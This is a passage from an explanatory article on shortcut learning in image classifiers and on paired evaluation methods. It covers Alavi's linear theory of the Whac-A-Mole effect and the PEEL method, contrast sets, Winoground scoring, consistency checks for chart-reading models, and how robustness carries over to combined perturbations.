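Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a semi-transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The watermark reduced ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even versions of CLIP that had not been trained on ImageNet were 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark.

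The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures, the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. Retraining on altered backgrounds had the same effect. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images. Across all classes, the accuracy drop caused by the watermark grew by 0.5 points after retraining on altered textures and shrank by 0.4 points after retraining on altered backgrounds.

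### A linear theory

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has a *core* feature, such as the shape of the car, and several shortcuts. A feature is *aligned* if it points to the correct label and *misaligned* if it points to the other. A linear classifier adds up the features, each with a strength that Alavi calls its *salience*.

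Training can include edits that set a shortcut at random and keep the label, such as giving each car a random background. A shortcut treated this way is *covered*. It no longer predicts the label, so the classifier gives it no weight. For a group of inputs with an aligned core, the classifier's margin is

$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{aligned}}}s_j-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{misaligned}}}s_j,$$

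where $s_j$ is the salience of shortcut $j$. The classifier is right on the group if $M$ is positive and wrong otherwise.

For logistic regression with unlimited data, the salience of a feature that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ is $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. A shortcut that agrees 95% of the time has a salience of $\ln 19\approx 2.94$, and random edits reduce $\rho$ to 0.5 and the salience to zero. Saliences add because the features are independent given the label. The same rule holds for the solution that gradient descent approaches when every uncovered feature always agrees with the label in training, except that a feature's salience is then the square of its size.

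If the core has a salience of 1 and each of two shortcuts has a salience of 2, the margins are:

| Covered in training | Both aligned | Only first misaligned | Only second misaligned | Both misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Second shortcut | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both shortcuts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no edits, the classifier is right when only the first shortcut is misaligned, because the core and the second shortcut together outweigh it, giving a margin of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Covering the second shortcut leaves the core too weak to outweigh the first, so the margin falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the classifier makes an error. The same edit raises the worst margin from −3 to −1.

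The classifier now fails on two groups instead of one. For logistic regression, a shortcut with a salience of 2 agrees with the label about 88% of the time. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the error rate on inputs with an aligned core therefore rises from 1.4% to 12%. A developer who covers only one shortcut may make the classifier worse for most users.

Covering a shortcut that is aligned in a group turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when the group's margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience. The group in which every uncovered shortcut is misaligned has the smallest margin. Covering any shortcut raises this smallest margin, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. UrbanCars shows this pattern, since the gap for one shortcut could grow while accuracy on images with two uncommon cues improved.

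### How many shortcuts need covering

A developer does not always have to cover every shortcut. The classifier is right on every group with an aligned core if the core's salience is greater than the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering the strongest shortcuts first meets this condition with the fewest shortcuts covered. For example, if the core has a salience of 3 and the shortcuts have saliences of 4, 2 and 0.5, covering the first is enough because the other two add up to only 2.5. Covering only the two weaker shortcuts would not be enough, because the remaining one has a salience of 4.

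In UrbanCars, two shortcuts each agree with the label 95% of the time. Without image edits, the core feature would have to agree with the label more than 99.7% of the time for logistic regression to be right on every group. Covering one shortcut lowers that threshold to 95%.

The theory also shows why testing one shortcut at a time can miss a problem. If the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts each have a salience of 0.8, the margin is 2.6 when both shortcuts are aligned, 1 when only one is, and −0.6 when neither is. If both start out aligned, changing one shortcut doesn't change the answer, but changing both does. A test that measured the change in margin would still detect each shortcut.

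These results require two strong assumptions, that the features are independent given the label and that every training input has all its covered shortcuts randomized together. In simulations that met both conditions, 98% of the predicted drops in group accuracy occurred. When Alavi edited only half the training inputs, the covered shortcuts kept some weight and 35% of the predicted drops occurred.

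An even mix of edits may affect the shortcuts unevenly. *GRIT* trains on pairs of UrbanCars images that differ only in the background or only in the object. With equal numbers of each kind, object changes account for only about 21% of the total squared difference in CLIP image features.

### Edits that change the right answer

An automatic editor may change the core feature by mistake. If it replaces a pond with a forest but also turns the duck into a sparrow, the image still has the label "waterbird", and training on it teaches the classifier to ignore the bird. Developers usually check the edits with another model, but it will accept some bad ones.

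Let $p$ be the probability that the core agrees with the label, and $\delta$ the share of accepted edits that reverse the core. The core then agrees with the label in a share $p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$ of the training inputs, which lowers its salience. For logistic regression, the classifier stays right on every group as long as $\delta$ is below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}},$$

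where $R$ is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. With $p=0.95$ and one uncovered shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, the limit is 5.6%. If every shortcut is covered, it is 50%. More coverage therefore makes training more tolerant of bad edits.

Far fewer mistakes can be harmful if the uncovered shortcuts always match the label in training. The classifier may then be able to fit an image of a sparrow labelled "waterbird" only by using a shortcut. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this. In theory, one genuine training example in which an uncovered shortcut does not match the label would also make the classifier give the core some weight again.

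### Networks trained with four shortcuts

To test the theory on deep networks, Alavi added four shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi then trained networks with each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, using five random seeds, and scored each network on all 16 combinations of aligned and misaligned shortcuts.

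ERM had 99.2% accuracy on test images like those in training but 0% on its worst group. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. Each shortcut was stronger than the core feature, so the theory predicts that only covering all four would protect every group, and the results match that prediction.

Covering one more shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy in 72.5% of the 512 possible cases, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut was aligned and an uncovered one was misaligned, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

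Contrary to the prediction of no effect, covering an aligned shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points in groups whose misaligned shortcuts were all covered already. Most of the loss came from covering the last shortcut, which left the network with only the animal to classify by. Some of the small photographs are hard to classify, and the network had been using aligned shortcuts to get them right. For the same reason, full coverage reduced accuracy on images like those in training from 99.2% to 73.0%, which is a large loss if the shortcuts would remain reliable in use.

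The effects of the shortcuts added up almost exactly in each image's margin, but not in accuracy. Alavi subtracted the effect of each misaligned shortcut from an image's margin and counted the images for which the result was positive. This predicted accuracy on combinations to within one percentage point on average. It is consistent with the results on UrbanCars, where misaligning each of two shortcuts separately lowered accuracy by 11 and 15 points, but misaligning both lowered it by 69. An image can lose much of its margin to one misaligned shortcut and still be classified correctly, but a second can then make the margin negative.

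Methods that use group labels did poorly here, with worst-group accuracies of 34.4% for group DRO and 43.6% for last-layer retraining. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number with all four shortcuts misaligned is 0.05, so group DRO had no training images from some groups.

Alavi then increased the number of shortcuts to eight and covered four of them. Learning to ignore those four did not teach the network to ignore the other four, and average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the uncovered shortcuts were misaligned.

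### Two shortcuts on real photographs

A second experiment added a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark to a newly built version of Waterbirds. The background matched the label in 95% of the training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Unlike in the original benchmark, every test bird appeared in all four combinations of background and watermark, so differences between the columns do not come from different birds.

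| Covered in training | Both aligned | Only background misaligned | Only watermark misaligned | Both misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when only the watermark was misaligned, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points when only the background was misaligned. Accuracy with both misaligned rose every time. The losses were much smaller than the benefits because the network was already good at recognizing the birds by their appearance. Calculated from its average saliences, the margin would be positive for every group. The changes in accuracy come from individual birds that were harder than average to recognize, so the theory predicts the direction of the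 changes but not their size.

Bad edits did more damage when only one shortcut was covered, as predicted. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong type of bird. With both shortcuts covered, accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 96.8%. The original theory had predicted limits of 10% and 50% bad edits, which were far too high because only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. After seeing the results, Alavi extended the theory to unequal classes and obtained limits of 3% and 21%, which fit the data.

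### Choosing the edits automatically

Alavi turned the theory into a training method called PEEL, for "propose, edit, evaluate, learn". It starts with an ERM model and a list of possible edits, then repeats four steps:

1. Apply each kind of edit and keep the images that a validator accepts.
2. Measure how far each edit moves the model's margin, and compare this with harmless changes such as flipping the image.
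3. Check 50 accepted images for each edit that has a larger effect, and drop the edit if too many of them have lost the correct label.
4. Retrain the model with the remaining edits applied at random.

The loop ends when no new edit passes. The second step measures the margin instead of counting changed answers, which mattered in the experiment with eight shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed an answer, because the other seven compensated. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no shortcuts with three of the five seeds, while the standard version found all eight every time.

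PEEL also calculates an upper limit on the model's error under the edits it has found, but the limit applies to one edit at a time. In one simulation, the model's ordinary error rate was 8.5%. Misaligning one of two uncovered shortcuts changed 24% of its answers, and misaligning the other changed 19.5%. These three figures add up to 52%, but the model was wrong every time when both shortcuts were misaligned and the core was aligned.

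On a rebuilt copy of UrbanCars, Alavi compared PEEL with methods that use group labels:

| Method | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | 95.0% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% |
| DFR | 94.2% | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% |
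| PEEL | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

Just Train Twice again reduced the background gap and widened the object gap. PEEL almost closed all three gaps without group labels, but only with images that Alavi had stored as separate layers, which let it swap the background or the object perfectly. Developers rarely have such layers for real photographs. None of the methods had its settings tuned, which may have held back some of the older ones.

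The variant MD-PEEL does not need a list of suspected shortcuts. It compares images that the model gets wrong or has difficulty classifying with those it classifies most confidently. Other AI models describe the two sets and suggest differences, such as more animals in one set. On UrbanCars, MD-PEEL identified both shortcuts, the background and the object, with all three seeds. When it could use the perfect edits, its worst-group accuracy matched PEEL's. This shows it can pick the right edits from a short list, which is easier than creating them.

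The results were much weaker when an image generator had to make the edits:

| Benchmark | ERM | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

Many edits left the shortcut unchanged, which was a more serious problem than damage to the birds and cars. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the background from one category to the other, and no editor that Alavi tried could reliably add or remove the watermark. An early version of the editor also redrew the main object in at least three-quarters of its attempts, and the validator accepted many of the results. Once Alavi restricted the editor to the area outside the object, it altered the object in at most 0.3% of the edited training images.

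On UrbanCars, generated edits produced a new Whac-A-Mole effect. Repainting the background often removed or replaced the object too, so the edits changed the object about 70% of the time but the background category less than half the time. In the run for which Alavi reports gaps, the object gap shrank from −10.1 to −2.8 points, while the background gap grew from −8.3 to −12.1.

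## Comparing answers to the same item across conditions

In Alavi's version of Waterbirds, every test bird appears in all four combinations of background and watermark. A table with one accuracy for each combination doesn't show whether the network missed the same birds each time. *Paired evaluation* tests the same items under several conditions and tracks each item's result across them.

### Five outcomes for one item

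Suppose a classifier names the species in 1,000 bird photographs, first clean and then with a mild blur that leaves every bird recognizable. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort such results into five outcomes. The table gives invented counts for two classifiers:

| Outcome | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times ($k$) | 880 | 800 |
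| Newly wrong ($h$): right when clean, wrong when blurred | 20 | 100 |
| Newly right ($r$): wrong when clean, right when blurred | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong both times with the same answer ($s$) | 85 | 15 |
| Wrong both times with different answers ($w$) | 15 | 5 |

Clean accuracy is $(k+h)/1000$ and blurred accuracy is $(k+r)/1000$, so the accuracy drop is $(h-r)/1000$. Large changes in opposite directions can therefore cancel. Both classifiers fall from 90% to 88%, but blur changes whether A is right on only 20 photographs, compared with 180 for B.

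The two accuracies only set limits on how many photographs are newly wrong. If a classifier's accuracies are 90% and then 88%, it gets between 78% and 88% of the photographs right both times, so between 2% and 12% are newly wrong. This range can be wider than the total share of photographs that become newly wrong or newly right. When Wei and colleagues tested 44 image classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs, the overall accuracies left the share right both times uncertain by an average of 23.3 percentage points, but only 13.9% of photographs were newly wrong or newly right.

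It helps if a paper also reports the share of answers that changed, which is $h+r+w$. In a task with only two labels, such as waterbird and landbird, two wrong answers to the same item must be the same, so $w$ is zero. The newly wrong share is then exactly half the sum of the accuracy drop and the share of answers that changed. With more labels, these figures can still leave a range of possible values for each of the five outcomes, but knowing the share for any one outcome would fix the other four.

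McNemar's test (1947) checks whether an accuracy drop could be due to chance. It ignores items that were right both times or wrong both times and compares the number that became wrong, $h$, with the number that became right, $r$. If the perturbation had no effect on accuracy, each item that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and $(h-r)^2/(h+r)$ would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

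For classifier A the value is 20, which is strong evidence that blur lowers accuracy. For classifier B it is 2.2, so the same two-point drop could easily be chance. Yet B's answers depend more on blur than A's do. The test measures only the net change in accuracy, so it cannot show that a perturbation leaves individual answers unchanged.

Pairing also makes the measured drop more precise, because an item that is hard in both conditions adds nothing to the difference. Wei and colleagues found that, under artificial corruptions, the variance of the paired difference was about a third of what two unrelated sets of photographs would give, so a paired test would need about a third as many photographs for the same precision. In their most extreme condition, where classifiers failed on nearly every photograph, pairing gave almost no benefit.

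### Four scores and an inequality

An evaluator can summarize the linked outcomes in several ways, and the choice can change which classifier looks better. Here are four scores for A and B:

| Score | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Share of items with the same answer in every condition, right or wrong | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| Worst-condition accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any single condition | 88% | 88% |
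| All-conditions accuracy | Share of items right in every condition | 88% | 80% |
| Newly wrong share | Share of items right when clean but wrong when perturbed | 2% | 10% |

Worst-condition accuracy can be computed without matching items across conditions, and it is the only one of the four measures that doesn't distinguish A from B. Consistency is the only one that evaluators can compute without knowing the right answers. A useless classifier can get a perfect score on both consistency and the newly wrong share. For example, one that answered "gull" to every photograph would have a consistency of 100% and a newly wrong share of zero.

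In the earlier example of 100 ducks shown on water and on grass, the classifier makes 10 mistakes on each background, so its worst-condition accuracy is 90% whichever ducks it misses. The share of ducks it gets right on both backgrounds is 90% if it misses the same 10 each time, but 80% if it misses a different 10.

All-conditions accuracy can never be higher than worst-condition accuracy. Let $C_{ic}$ be 1 if the model is right on item $i$ under condition $c$, and 0 otherwise. For each item, the smallest of these values across conditions cannot exceed the value under any particular condition. Averaging over all $N$ items preserves the inequality for every condition, including the worst one:

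$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{c} C_{ic}\;\le\;\min_{c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{ic}.$$

The left side is all-conditions accuracy and the right side is worst-condition accuracy. They are equal only if every item the model misses under any condition is an item it also misses under the worst condition.

All-conditions accuracy is lowest when the failures are spread over as many different items as possible. It then equals 100% minus the sum of the error rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. With ten conditions at 90% accuracy each, it can range from 0% to 90%, and it would be about 35% if failures under different conditions were independent. Adding a condition can lower the score but not raise it, so two figures are comparable only if they cover the same conditions.

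The right score depends on how people will use the model. Someone who always photographs birds at dusk needs high accuracy at dusk, and worst-condition accuracy is a lower limit on that. A delivery robot that must recognize the same door in all weathers needs to be right about it under every condition, which is closer to what all-conditions accuracy measures. If one of the conditions combines several perturbations, researchers can also use the linked record to find emergent failures and compensated successes. Emergent failures are items that the model passes under every perturbation alone but fails when they are combined. Compensated successes are items that it fails under at least one perturbation alone but passes when they are combined.

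### Contrast sets

Researchers had already scored groups of related items together in tests where the edits change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to existing language test examples, usually changing the right answer. In one dataset, NLVR2, a model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One sentence correctly describes two chow dogs facing each other, and changing the dogs to cats or two dogs to three makes it false.

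The edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, so they are not valid perturbations. They can reveal a model that fails to change its answer when it should, while valid perturbations can reveal unwarranted changes. A classifier that always answered "gull" would pass every consistency test but fail any contrast set that replaced the gull with another bird.

Specialists, usually the datasets' creators, edited examples from 10 datasets by hand. They chose the edits without using a model, to avoid building the sets around one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues then measured "contrast consistency", the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. This is a form of all-conditions accuracy, despite its name.

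The results for five of the datasets, with models that were at or near the best of the time, were:

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Perspectrum: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
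| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

Each IMDb set has one original review and one edited version. The model got 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions right, which implies that it got both right in at least 78.0% of pairs. The measured share was slightly lower, at 77.8%, presumably because the original accuracy comes from a different selection of reviews. The model therefore rarely got both versions wrong, as one would expect if it sometimes gave both the same answer, since that answer must be right for one and wrong for the other.

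To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets, with different people answering and editing. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples. On the dataset with the 6.8-point drop, the model's score fell by 15.1 points, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's drop but not all of it.

Parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of sentences, had the lowest score among the tasks that ordinary tests had suggested were nearly solved. The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser got every version right in only 17.3% of sets of sentences like these. It nearly always attached the phrase to the same word, regardless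 of the phrase's wording.

A low score on a contrast set shows that a model has a fault, but a model with a high score may still have faults the set doesn't test, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Winoground's group score

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied similar scoring to models that judge how well a caption fits an image. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that ignores word order cannot tell the captions apart.

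The model rates all four pairings of image and caption, and Thrush and colleagues calculate three scores from the ratings:

- The *text score* is the share of examples in which the model prefers the right caption for both images.
- The *image score* is the share in which it prefers the right image for both captions.
- The *group score* is the share in which it does both.

(*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses the names "text score" and "image score" the other way round, which does not affect the group score.)

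Random ratings would give a text score and an image score of 25% each, because each score requires the model to win two independent comparisons. The group score requires both correct pairings to have higher ratings than both incorrect ones. Only one of the six ways to choose the two highest-rated pairings out of four meets this requirement, so random ratings would give a group score of one in six.

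| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL, the model with the best group score | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below chance. A model can score below chance if it has a fixed preference. For example, a model that rates the same image higher for both captions makes half its choices correctly, but its image score is zero. Thrush and colleagues suspect that models had such a preference when both images came from the same photo series, since most models had a group score of 0% on those examples.

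Models of the same type as CLIP were still below chance three years later. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 10.8% for SigLIP 2 and 13.3% for its largest version. These models only rate how well an image and a text match, so the results do not show how well current multimodal chat models would do.

### When a model is consistently wrong

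Because consistency requires no answer key, researchers also use it to estimate whether a model's answer to a new question is right. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, tested this with charts, which a program can redraw in another style without changing the data or the right answer. They showed each chart in eight styles to three vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025. Depending on the model, between 59% and 73% of the charts received at least two different answers.

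Khanbayov and Kurban measured agreement as the share of the eight answers that match the most common one. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91. But it measures only how concentrated the answers are, so a model that answers "40" five times and three other numbers once each has lower agreement than a model that answers "50" eight times, even if the right answer is 40.

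Whether high agreement implies a right answer depends on how varied the model's mistakes are. If its wrong answers are always split evenly between two alternatives, neither can account for more than half of the total, so agreement above 50% means that the most common answer is right. If they are split between three, agreement above a third is enough. If the model always makes the same mistake, no level of agreement is enough. (This assumes enough styles for the observed shares to be accurate.)

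The models' mistakes varied little. On charts where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up 67% to 75% of all wrong answers. An agreement threshold in that range would be too low for about half of those charts.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make the problem worse. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of the models on its own most common answers in five runs. On chart types left out of training, agreement rose in every run, but the accuracy of the most common answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. Another team had reported gains from a similar method on ordinary photographs, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why the results differ.

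### Errors that survive every consistency check

The extreme case is a model that makes the same mistake in every style. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, give the example of a model that always reports twice the right value. If a bar is 30 high, the model answers 60 whatever the colours, font or plotting software. Its consistency is 100%, and testing more styles will never expose the error. Checking the answers against a key does expose it, because all-conditions accuracy is 0%.

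An evaluator without an answer key can still find the error by changing the data instead of the style. The right answer should then change by a known amount, and the evaluator can check whether the model's answer changes to match. The type of edit matters:

- If the evaluator triples the data, the bar's height becomes 90 and the model answers 180. That is three times its earlier answer of 60, so the model passes.
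- If the evaluator adds 10 to the data, the bar's height becomes 40 and the model answers 80. Its earlier answer plus 10 would be 70, so the model fails.

More generally, suppose a model reports $\alpha a+\beta$ when the right value is $a$. If the data are multiplied by $c$, the model's new answer differs from $c$ times its old one by $\beta(1-c)$. If $\delta$ is added to the data, the new answer differs from the old one plus $\delta$ by $\delta(\alpha-1)$. When $c$ is not 1 and $\delta$ is not 0, both differences are zero only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, that is, if the model reads the chart correctly. The two edits together therefore detect every error of this form, but neither does so alone.

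Comparing answers before and after an edit does not reveal an error if applying the edit and the error in either order gives the same result. A style change should not alter the correct answer, and an error that does not depend on style gives the same wrong answer before and after the change, so the comparison does not reveal it. Adding more style changes to a set of data edits therefore cannot expose more of these errors.

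Mixed-up labels are harder to detect. If a model confuses bars A and B, swapping the labels A and B will not reveal it. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that no set of swaps can detect every mix-up, but their proof covers only swaps of one fixed pair. Swapping B with C would expose this confusion, and swaps of enough different pairs would in theory expose every mix-up. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend shifting every label by one place instead. This flagged 66 of 150 six-category charts, compared with 8 for a single swap.

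In the same study, one model answered questions about 900 charts. On 97 of them (10.8%), its answer was wrong even though at least three-quarters of its answers across styles agreed. A score based on data edits flagged 53.6% of these errors while wrongly flagging 14% of correct answers. The model's confidence in the words it produced flagged 25.8% at the same false-alarm rate. Consistency across styles flagged none, because the selection included only cases with high agreement.

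Detection varied widely by chart type. The edits detected all 37 of these errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts, where confusion between labels is probably common. In a separate sample of 200 wrong answers, Khanbayov and Kurban classified three-quarters as errors of the form $\alpha a+\beta$, of which the edits detected 92.1%, and the rest as label mix-ups, of which they detected 29.8%.

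The method works only when the data behind a chart is available. Two of the five edits also made the questions easier, so some of the discrepancies may come from the change in difficulty. An answer that passes all the edits can still be wrong. Of the 97 consistent errors, 28 produced no discrepancy under any edit.

### What summary counts can settle

Evaluators do not always need to keep the full record for every item. Wei and colleagues worked out what can be learned from less information when a classifier gives an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines. They kept the clean and perturbed predictions fixed and considered every way of matching them within each class:

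| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| How far did accuracy fall? | The two accuracies |
| How many wrong answers does the classifier give after the perturbation? | The perturbed predictions alone |
| How many items are newly wrong? | Clean accuracy and the number right both times |
| How many answers stayed right but fell below the threshold? | The number right both times in each class gives a range; an exact figure generally needs the link |
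| How many confident right answers became confident wrong ones? | All five outcome counts can give a narrower range; an exact figure generally needs the link |

Counts of right and wrong predictions may not be enough, as an example with two photographs shows. Suppose a classifier withholds any prediction with a confidence below 0.8. Its predictions for the two clean photographs are both right, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the perturbation, one prediction is still right, with a confidence of 0.6, and the other is wrong, with a confidence of 0.8. The counts are the same whichever photograph the classifier now gets wrong: one right in both conditions and one newly wrong. If it still gets the 0.9 photograph right, its confidence on that photograph has only fallen below the threshold. If it now gets that photograph wrong, a confident right answer has become a confident wrong one.

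For answers that stayed right but fell below the threshold, Wei and colleagues proved that the number right both times in each class gives the same range as all five outcome counts. The same is true for the average loss of confidence among items that stayed right. A paper that omits the item-level results could therefore report only that count for each class without widening either range.

The range can still be wide. For one classifier and one set of printed photographs, the counts limited the share of images that stayed right but fell below the threshold to between 19.0% and 26.0%. The true figure, from the linked record, was 23.2%. For confident right answers that became confident wrong ones, the range was only 0.4% to 0.6%. Using the full five counts narrowed the range for these confident reversals in 195 of 450 combinations of classifier and condition.

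Two policies can sometimes be ranked even when the ranges for their average losses overlap. Wei and colleagues compared two thresholds on the same printed photographs by averaging both kinds of loss. The average loss ranged from 14.9 to 18.4 points for one threshold and from 16.7 to 20.3 for the other. But the highest average loss for the better threshold and the lowest for the worse one require different matchings, and only one matching can be real. Under any single matching, the better threshold's average loss is at least 1.5 points lower.

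### Predicting failures on real photographs

The link is needed to decide which individual photographs to test next. Physical tests take time, so Wei and colleagues asked whether quick artificial corruptions could predict which images would fail. They used existing collections in which other researchers had rephotographed ImageNet pictures, from a screen under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings and from prints under 162.

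For each image that a classifier got right when clean, they applied nine types of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at two strengths. They averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the right class and ranked the images from lowest to highest. The table gives the share of all failures found by testing the riskiest 20% of images, under mild conditions, in which the classifiers' average accuracy was at least 40%:

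| Ranking method | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Average probability under 18 flips, shifts and similar changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |

The result for prints is better than it looks. About 36% of the images failed on average, so even with a perfect ranking, a 20% budget could have covered only about 64% of the failures. The corruption ranking had an AUC of 0.854 for screens and 0.801 for prints.

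The information came from the individual image, not just its class. When Wei and colleagues swapped scores between images of the same class, the AUC fell to 0.55 for screens and 0.58 for prints. With only six corruptions, chosen at random, the ranking still kept 81% of its advantage over clean confidence for screens and 92% for prints.

It is less clear why corruptions predicted failures better than flips and shifts. They also caused more mistakes, so their advantage may come from their strength rather than their type. The results held when Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other half of the images, but they used the same classifiers and camera settings.

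Wei and colleagues applied each corruption alone, but every new photograph combined a lighting level with a particular sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Responses to single corruptions still helped predict responses to these combinations under mild conditions. Under the most extreme print conditions, where about 96% of the images failed, the AUC was 0.512, barely better than guessing.

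## Whether robustness to single perturbations carries over to combinations

Evaluators usually apply perturbations one at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. They then have to assume that a model robust to each one alone will also be robust to several at once. Wei and colleagues found some support for this on rephotographed images, but only under mild conditions. Experiments on simulated robots and corrupted images test the assumption directly.

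### Three success rates

Suppose a model passes 95% of items under each of six perturbations applied alone. Three different figures could describe how it handles all six:

- The *predicted success* multiplies the six rates, giving $0.95^6$, or 73.5%. This is the share of items that would pass all six single tests if failures under different perturbations were independent.
- The *share passing every perturbation alone* is all-conditions accuracy over the six single tests, so it requires paired results. It could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how far the failures fall on the same items.
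- The *combined success* is the pass rate when all six perturbations are applied to the same item at once. The single tests put no limit on it, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, call these $S_{\text{indep}}$, $S_{\text{conj}}$ and $S_{\text{sim}}$, and split the error of the prediction into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{indep}}=\underbrace{(S_{\text{conj}}-S_{\text{indep}})}_{\text{shared vulnerability}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{conj}})}_{\text{added change}}.$$

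For example, suppose that 80% of the items pass every perturbation when each is applied alone, and 65% pass the combination. The combined success rate is 8.5 points below the prediction of 73.5%. This gap is the sum of +6.5 points from shared vulnerability and −15 points from the added change, so comparing the result only with the prediction would miss almost half of the 15-point loss.

Shared vulnerability is positive when the same items tend to fail several single tests. It can arise because some items are harder than others. If half the items always succeed and the other half succeed 90% of the time under each of six perturbations, independently, the success rate under each perturbation is 95%, but only 76.6% of items pass all six.

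The added change is the rate of compensated successes (cases that fail at least one perturbation alone but pass the combination) minus the rate of emergent failures (cases that pass every perturbation alone but fail the combination). An added change of −15 points could mean 15% emergent failures and no compensated successes, or 25% emergent failures and 10% compensated successes.

### What counts as an interaction

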